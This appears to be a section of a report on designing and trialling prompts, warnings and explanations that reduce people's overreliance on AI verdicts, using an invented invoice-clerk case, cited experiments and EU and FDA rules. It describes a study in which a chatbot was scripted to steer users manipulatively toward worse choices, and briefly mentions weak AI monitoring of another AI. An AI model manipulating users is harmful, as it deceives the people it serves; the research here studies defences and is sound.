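Software can also show a warning only when it detects a problem. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers scripted the chatbot to try to manipulate participants at ten points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative, which it described in one plain sentence.

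Some participants saw a cartoon dog beside the chat, which barked when a separate model detected manipulation. The dog showed one group of 30 a short prompt that they could dismiss. Another group had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups read about manipulative tactics beforehand, and the control group had no help.

People without help went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. The dismissible warning reduced this to 53.7% (p = 0.004 after correction). People who had to write a reply went along 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either other rate. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a written reply adds protection, but with only 30 people in each group, it also doesn't show that the reply did harm.

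Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted attempts at manipulation, and the warnings didn't significantly change this. A prompt like this can therefore change a user's decision without making them better at explaining what was wrong. The compliance rate covers only the manipulative messages, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also put people off good suggestions.

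Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The health warnings may have had a similar problem, since people who disliked analytical thinking were less confident about when to use an LLM after reading the cards. Asking users to think may therefore be least helpful for those most likely to accept answers without thinking. Showing these users the deciding fact may help them more than asking another question.

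### Getting used to prompts

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more they see it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure it properly. Participants saw 15 predictions in the student experiment, ten attempts at manipulation in the chatbot experiment and five plans in the writing experiment, all in a single session. The clerk might see 100 prompts in a few days.

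Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them, although varying a warning's appearance slowed the decline. They also describe a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded messages that interrupted a task much more often than the same messages shown at a less demanding moment. But in an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

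The same problem arises with AI agents that ask permission before each action. If users approve harmful requests as often as harmless ones, or approve long requests faster than anyone could read them, that suggests they have stopped reading. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests may be harmless.

### What a prompt costs

Suppose the clerk uses design A and accepts 12 of the 15 wrong verdicts. The company adds a question that takes one minute to answer and halves the number of wrong verdicts the clerk accepts. Answering it for all 100 invoices takes 100 minutes and catches six more errors, or about 17 minutes per additional error.

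The company could instead ask the question only about the 30 invoices on which the AI is least confident. The saving depends on how many of the 12 accepted errors are among them.

| Invented example | Minutes spent on prompts | Errors among the prompted invoices | Extra errors caught | Minutes per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 invoices | 100 | 12 | 6 | 17 |
| The 30 least certain, if confidence is informative | 30 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 |
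| The 30 least certain, if confidence is uninformative | 30 | 3.6 on average | 1.8 on average | 17 |

With informative confidence scores, the clerk catches two thirds as many errors as with prompting everywhere, in less than a third of the time. If the scores are no better than chance, as Xu and colleagues found when an AI had to judge whether another AI was behaving suspiciously, the 30 invoices are in effect a random sample. The clerk then spends as much time per error caught as with prompting everywhere and catches far fewer errors.

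Even with good scores, the company may do better to show the prompt on all 100 invoices instead of only the 30. Checking the other 70 would take 70 more minutes and catch two more errors, which is 35 minutes per error. The company should include them if a missed error causes more than 35 minutes of extra work.

The minute covers only the question. A clerk who doubts a verdict must then read the contract to find the right answer, which takes 12 minutes. If the prompt made the clerk doubt only the six wrong verdicts, prompting on all 100 invoices would take 100 + 72 = 172 minutes, or about 29 per error caught. But if the prompt only made the clerk warier and left their d′ at 0.72, cutting the accepted errors from 12 to six would also mean doubting about 22 more right verdicts. Reading all 28 contracts would bring the total to 436 minutes, or about 73 per error caught. Most of that time would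 go to checking right verdicts, so a shorter question would save little.

Habituation would make matters worse. If the prompt eventually stopped only one in ten of the 12 errors, clerks would spend 83 minutes on the question alone for each error caught. Clerks who stopped reading the question might answer in five seconds, which would look like an improvement in any report on response times.

### Wording, timing and frequency

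The clerk should have to look at the evidence to answer the question. In the earlier example, the AI approved the electrician's invoice on the wrong assumption that all the work took place after 6 p.m.

| Invented prompt | What the clerk can do without checking |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Press "Yes" |
| "AI can make mistakes. Please verify this answer." | Ignore it |
| "What if the evening rate did not apply?" | Reply that the charge would be too high, without finding out whether the rate applies |
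| "When did the electrician start work? See page 2 of the time sheet." | Guess, but a wrong guess leaves a record |

The last prompt replaces a vague request for caution with a check that takes a few seconds, and it names an assumption so the clerk doesn't have to think of one. If the clerk types "1 p.m.", the software can compare this with the 6 p.m. rule and point out the conflict. Such a question is worth asking only if the software can't reliably read the time sheet itself.

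One question is usually enough. Ghosh and colleagues found no clear benefit from asking two sets of questions, and in the cartoon dog experiment, requiring participants to write a paragraph worked no better than showing a warning they could dismiss. Giving a number, a date or a click on the relevant line takes less effort than writing a sentence, and the answer is easier to compare with the document. The question shouldn't hint that the verdict is wrong, because most verdicts are right and a leading question would make the clerk reject some of them.

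The prompt should appear when the clerk has the evidence in view and before the "Accept" button becomes active. Interrupting clerks halfway through a clause makes them more likely to dismiss the question. If the company wants an independent first answer, the clerk has to give it before seeing the verdict, because they can't forget a verdict they have already read. Asking for a first answer is practical only when the evidence is short enough to judge quickly.

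Prompts should appear most often where an error is likely or expensive. A $50,000 invoice may deserve one even if the AI is confident, while an uncertain verdict on a $20 invoice may not. But if prompts appear only on uncertain verdicts, clerks may assume that verdicts without prompts are safe. Also showing prompts on a few randomly chosen invoices makes clerks less likely to assume this and helps measure how many errors occur among confident verdicts.

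Changing the colour of a warning may slow habituation, but questions about the particular invoice already vary from one invoice to the next. A clerk who has to find a start time on one and a signature on another can't give the same answer to both. The company can also review the answers and should remove any question that nearly every clerk answers the same way and that rarely changes a decision, so that clerks can focus on other questions.

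## Testing a design before and after release

Nearly all the evidence for quoting a clause beside a charge, or for asking when an electrician started work, comes from people who weren't invoice clerks. So a company has to run a trial to find out whether a new screen helps its own clerks.

### Setting up the trial

Suppose the hypothetical company assigns clerks at random to three groups. All of them judge the same invoices and can open the full contracts.

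| Invented trial | What the clerk sees | What comparing it with the new design shows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Invoice and contract | Whether the AI and its screen help at all |
| Answer only | The same, with the AI's verdict | Whether the explanation adds anything to the verdict |
| New design | The same, with the verdict, the quoted clause and the weakest point | — |

Leaving out the first group would save money, but the company could then learn only which screen works better, not whether clerks do better with either screen than alone. If clerks already use a screen with a long rationale, the company needs a fourth group that uses it, because the new design would replace that screen. All the groups should work during the same weeks, since practice alone made the unassisted raters in Jain and colleagues' study more accurate.

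The trial should use mistakes the AI has actually made, with the explanations it gave, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. If the evaluator invents the errors, they may be easier to see than real ones, like the wall crossings in the maze studies. The trial must also include mistakes that the new screen can't reveal, such as relying on a clause that a later amendment replaced. It should include several dozen wrong verdicts, with each clerk seeing a few, so that the result doesn't depend on three or four unusual invoices.

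A flat fee gives clerks little reason to care about the outcome. The company could pay a bonus that falls by one unit for each right verdict they reject and by ten for each wrong one they accept, if those are the losses it expects in practice. Clerks should also work at their normal pace, because they may skip a check at the end of the month that they would do carefully in a quiet room.

The participants should know what the intended users know. Crowd workers are easy to recruit, but they may not understand a rate schedule, and an explanation that helps them may only slow down an experienced clerk. The company should therefore recruit both new and experienced clerks, and randomise within each category.

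Before anyone sees a result, the evaluator writes down the main comparison, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the rule for adopting the design. The rule might require overreliance to fall and underreliance to rise by no more than five percentage points. Without such a plan, an evaluator who makes enough comparisons can easily find an apparent success by chance. If a design has no effect and the evaluator makes nine independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 37%.

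### How many people to recruit

Suppose 60% of wrong verdicts get past clerks who see only the answer, and the company wants to detect a fall to 45%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

judgements per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.45. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (its power). The result is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 judgements of wrong verdicts in each group, not counting judgements of right verdicts. Halving the difference to be detected, from 15 points to 7.5, would roughly quadruple the number needed.

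The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but one clerk's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each clerk judges m wrong verdicts and the correlation between two judgements by the same clerk is ρ, the evaluator multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four wrong verdicts per clerk and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. The trial then needs 272 judgements from 68 clerks in each group.

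| Wrong verdicts per clerk | Multiplier | Judgements per group | Clerks per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 170 | 170 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 272 | 68 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 408 | 51 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 680 | 43 |

Giving each clerk more invoices soon stops helping, because with this correlation the trial needs at least 34 clerks per group no matter how many invoices each one judges.

Several published experiments fall well short of these numbers. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group, each judging four wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.2, an experiment of that size has only about a 40% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%. Comparing accuracy takes even more judgements than comparing overreliance. Detecting the difference between design A's 83% and design B's 88% would take about 775 judgements per group, before allowing for correlation.

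Three groups of 68 require 204 clerks, more than most companies employ. A smaller company can have every clerk use both the old and the new screen, on different invoices and in random order. This removes differences between clerks from the comparison, so 34 clerks in total would be enough if each judged four wrong verdicts on each screen and the new screen helped everyone about equally. But habits clerks pick up on the first screen may carry over to the second.

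### When errors are rare

In the experiments by Kim, Palod, Schemmer, Yazan and their colleagues, the AI was wrong half the time. This lets researchers see how each participant responds to many wrong answers, but it may also change how participants behave, because someone who notices that half the answers are wrong has good reason to doubt all of them.

The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. Suppose clerks discriminate as well as the one using design B (d′ = 1.82), both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and clerks accept verdicts at the threshold that gives the most correct decisions.

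| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Overreliance | Right verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 15% | 52% | 97% |
| 5% | 76% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The clerks in every row are equally good at spotting mistakes. Overreliance rises because doubting a verdict is less often worthwhile when nearly all verdicts are right. A company could therefore find that its clerks accept 18% of wrong verdicts in a trial where half the verdicts are wrong, but 52% after it releases the same screen with the same AI.

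Higher stakes for accepting a wrong verdict have the opposite effect. If accepting one were ten times as bad as rejecting a right verdict, the best threshold with 15% of verdicts wrong would reduce overreliance to about 11%. Real clerks won't adjust their thresholds this precisely. They may also stop looking for mistakes they seldom find, which would lower d′, an effect the model leaves out.

The company can run two tests. A short one with half the verdicts wrong efficiently compares how well clerks tell right verdicts from wrong ones with each screen. A longer one at the real error rate measures how many wrong verdicts they accept. When 15% of verdicts are wrong, a clerk has to judge 27 invoices to see four wrong ones, which takes about an hour with the two-minute clause check. With 68 clerks and the same correlation of 0.2, the 23 correct verdicts would measure the change in underreliance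 to within about four percentage points, if underreliance starts near design A's 6%.

At an error rate of 1%, four wrong verdicts would take 400 invoices, far too many for one session. The company would have to plant known errors in the clerks' ordinary work after release and have software block any resulting payment. It should tell clerks that some invoices are tests, but not which ones.

### Quality scores and simulated users

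Trials with real users are slow, so developers look for substitutes. They may ask users which version they prefer, but Ghosh and colleagues' participants gave the highest helpfulness ratings to a pair of prompts that didn't significantly reduce overreliance. Developers may also score the quality of the text or have a language model simulate a user.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used the third substitute to test the second. A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use for 60 weeks, and standard software calculated how much each input raised or lowered each forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these figures into short narratives, of a kind that had scored 4 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as judges, making 2,730 judgements across several tasks. They did the tasks with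 and without the narratives, but always had the underlying figures.

| Task for the judges | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative | Confidence (out of 5) without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 42% | 39% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Predict how a forecast would change with different inputs | 53% | 58% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate a forecast's error after seeing five worked examples | 36% | 40% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
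| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95% | 98% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30% | 15% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

In the third task, the narratives accompanied only the examples. For the last task, the researchers corrupted the inputs so that past electricity use looked too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The narratives described the resulting forecasts as if they made sense, and the judges' success in spotting these forecasts fell by half. This was the only significant change in accuracy.

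With narratives, the judges flagged fewer of the unreliable forecasts but also called more of the reliable ones reliable. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′, calculated from both rates) was about 1.1 with or without a narrative. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the narratives made the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts, but the narratives seem instead to have made them more willing to accept any forecast, as rationales often do with people.

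The evidence that narratives inflate confidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the first task, adding a narrative to the same figures raised confidence by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The researchers then repeated the task with a placebo, a narrative written about a different week. Confidence was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the correct narrative (p = 0.002) and 3.90 with the placebo (p = 0.051). They attribute the increase to the mere presence of text, but they base this on finding no clear difference between the correct narrative and the placebo.

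The results also varied between experiments. The judges' accuracy with the right narrative was 39% in one experiment and 48% in the other, although the task and information were apparently the same in both. That gap is larger than any effect of the narratives on the first three tasks.

The study is good evidence that a high quality score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, at least for these judges. It can't show what people would do, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. They cite work by Bona and others in which language models reproduced people's overall conclusions about explanations but were less reliable at checking numbers. A simulated clerk also has no deadline and can read a 40-page contract in seconds, so it can't show whether quoting a clause makes checking easy enough that a tired person will do it. Language models are more useful for preparing a trial, for example by finding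 test invoices with ambiguous wording.

Lukassen and colleagues recommend testing explanations on unusual inputs as well as typical ones. They also suggest showing a warning about abnormal data separately, before the narrative, so that fluent prose can't obscure it. For the clerk, the warning could be a line above the verdict that reads "This supplier has never charged for evening work before."

### What conversation records show

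After release, a company has records of what users did, and chatbot conversations are the largest source of these. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. They came from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers.

A language model sorted the users' messages. "Are you sure?" counted as checking, a competing claim such as "The notice says Monday" counted as challenging, and carrying on without either counted as accepting. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

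In the records, about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right about two thirds of the time in a small manual audit, which would lower the ratio of appeals to web addresses from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. A company that counted phrases like "according to the contract" as evidence would greatly overestimate how much its users could check.

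The wording of an answer was only weakly related to what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, checking became 10% more common relative to accepting, and challenging 4% more common. The pattern varied by task, and in technical help, uncertainty went with more checking but less challenging. Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations, so an average of 28.7% could include many users who never question anything. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers.

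Such records can't show whether people relied on the chatbot appropriately. They don't establish which answers were wrong, so they can't be used to calculate an overreliance rate. They also omit clicks on links and searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up the answer in another window and found it correct would count as accepting. The analysis also leaves out anyone who read an answer and never replied. The categories are uncertain too. One person reviewed 200 messages that the language model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively, but nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed.

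Biswas and Lin's comparisons are also observational. Chatbots may express more doubt about harder questions, and users might have queried those answers anyway. A company can avoid this problem by giving the new screen to a random half of its clerks at first and comparing the two halves' records.

The invented company could record much more than a chat transcript contains, including whether the clerk opened page 31, for how long, and what the clerk decided. It would still need to know which verdicts were wrong, and complaints would reveal underreliance more often than overreliance. A supplier whose sound invoice the clerk rejected will soon call, but one who was overpaid may say nothing.

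Random audits can estimate how often accepted verdicts are wrong. Suppose a second clerk spends 40 hours reading the whole contract for 200 randomly chosen invoices whose verdicts the first clerk accepted. If 13% of those verdicts are wrong, the audit will estimate false trust to within about five percentage points. Clerks already read the contract whenever they reject a verdict, so the company can also count the wrong verdicts they rejected. It can then scale both counts up to all its invoices and combine them to estimate overreliance. It should repeat the audit whenever the AI changes, because a new model may make different mistakes.

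### Effects over months

A single session can't show whether a benefit lasts or what happens to people's skills. In the short workshop paper *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) argues that researchers have mostly tested prompts and similar techniques within single sessions, and that companies can't assume the effects persist. Besides habituation, de Jong worries that professionals who reflect only when software prompts them to may lose the habit of reflecting on their own, so that the prompts themselves become a cause of lost skill. The paper reports no new data to test this hypothesis.

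The longer studies that de Jong describes mostly measured trust, reliance or performance. Kahr and others found that trust in an AI changed over a series of legal decisions, depending on its accuracy, the type of explanation and when its errors occurred. In another study, logistics experts came to trust a planning system although they recognised its imperfections. Riedl and Bogert followed chess players who received feedback from an AI and found that whether the players improved depended on how they chose to use it.

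Better results with an AI don't show that its users have become more skilled. De Jong cites an experiment by Fernandes and others in which people did better with an LLM but became overconfident about their accuracy. In another, by Goh and others, access to an LLM didn't improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the LLM alone outperformed them. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance on a particular answer from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement. They consider the loss of a narrow skill such as mental arithmetic less worrying because calculators are reliable. This reasoning is weaker for an AI that gets 15 invoices in 100 wrong, since the clerk needs the skill to catch its mistakes.

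To measure clerks' own skill, the hypothetical company could have them judge 20 invoices without the AI before release, after three months and after a year, using different invoices of equal difficulty each time. If some offices get the screen a year later than others, their clerks' scores will show how much skill would have changed without it. If a clerk scores worse alone but just as well with the AI, ordinary accuracy figures would not show the decline in skill.

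Results may differ between novices and experts. De Jong suggests that withholding the AI's answer could help a novice learn to reason independently, while an expert who can already judge the advice may find it tedious. Adapting the screen to each person would require the software to assess people's competence, and experienced staff may resent being told that they need help thinking. De Jong also points out that workplaces that reward speed leave little time for prompts that slow people down. A trial that pays clerks to be careful may therefore overstate the benefit in an office that judges them by invoices processed per hour.

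### Rules that may apply to a design

In the European Union, the main provision is Article 14 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

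According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, an article in a European law journal, providers must enable awareness of automation bias. Article 14 of the Act sets no maximum rate of overreliance, so a warning might partly meet this duty without changing how many wrong answers people accept.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must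 comply by 2 August 2030.

An invoice checker would probably not count as high-risk. The amended Article 4 covers AI more broadly and already applies. It requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The previous version required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

Under a 2016 US law, software that helps clinicians make decisions isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth, which concerns explanations, is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance, issued on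 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, isn't legally binding.

The fourth criterion is similar to the idea of making an answer easy to check, but it covers the software's purpose and the information it gives, not what clinicians do with that information. Software could supply the basis for every recommendation and still have users who never read it. A clinician with 30 seconds to act also can't review a basis that takes five minutes to read. The National Law Review reports that, under the FDA's 2026 revision, the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it applies this criterion.

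Good explanations can't exempt every product. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so a system that analyses mammograms remains a medical device even if a radiologist can easily check its findings.
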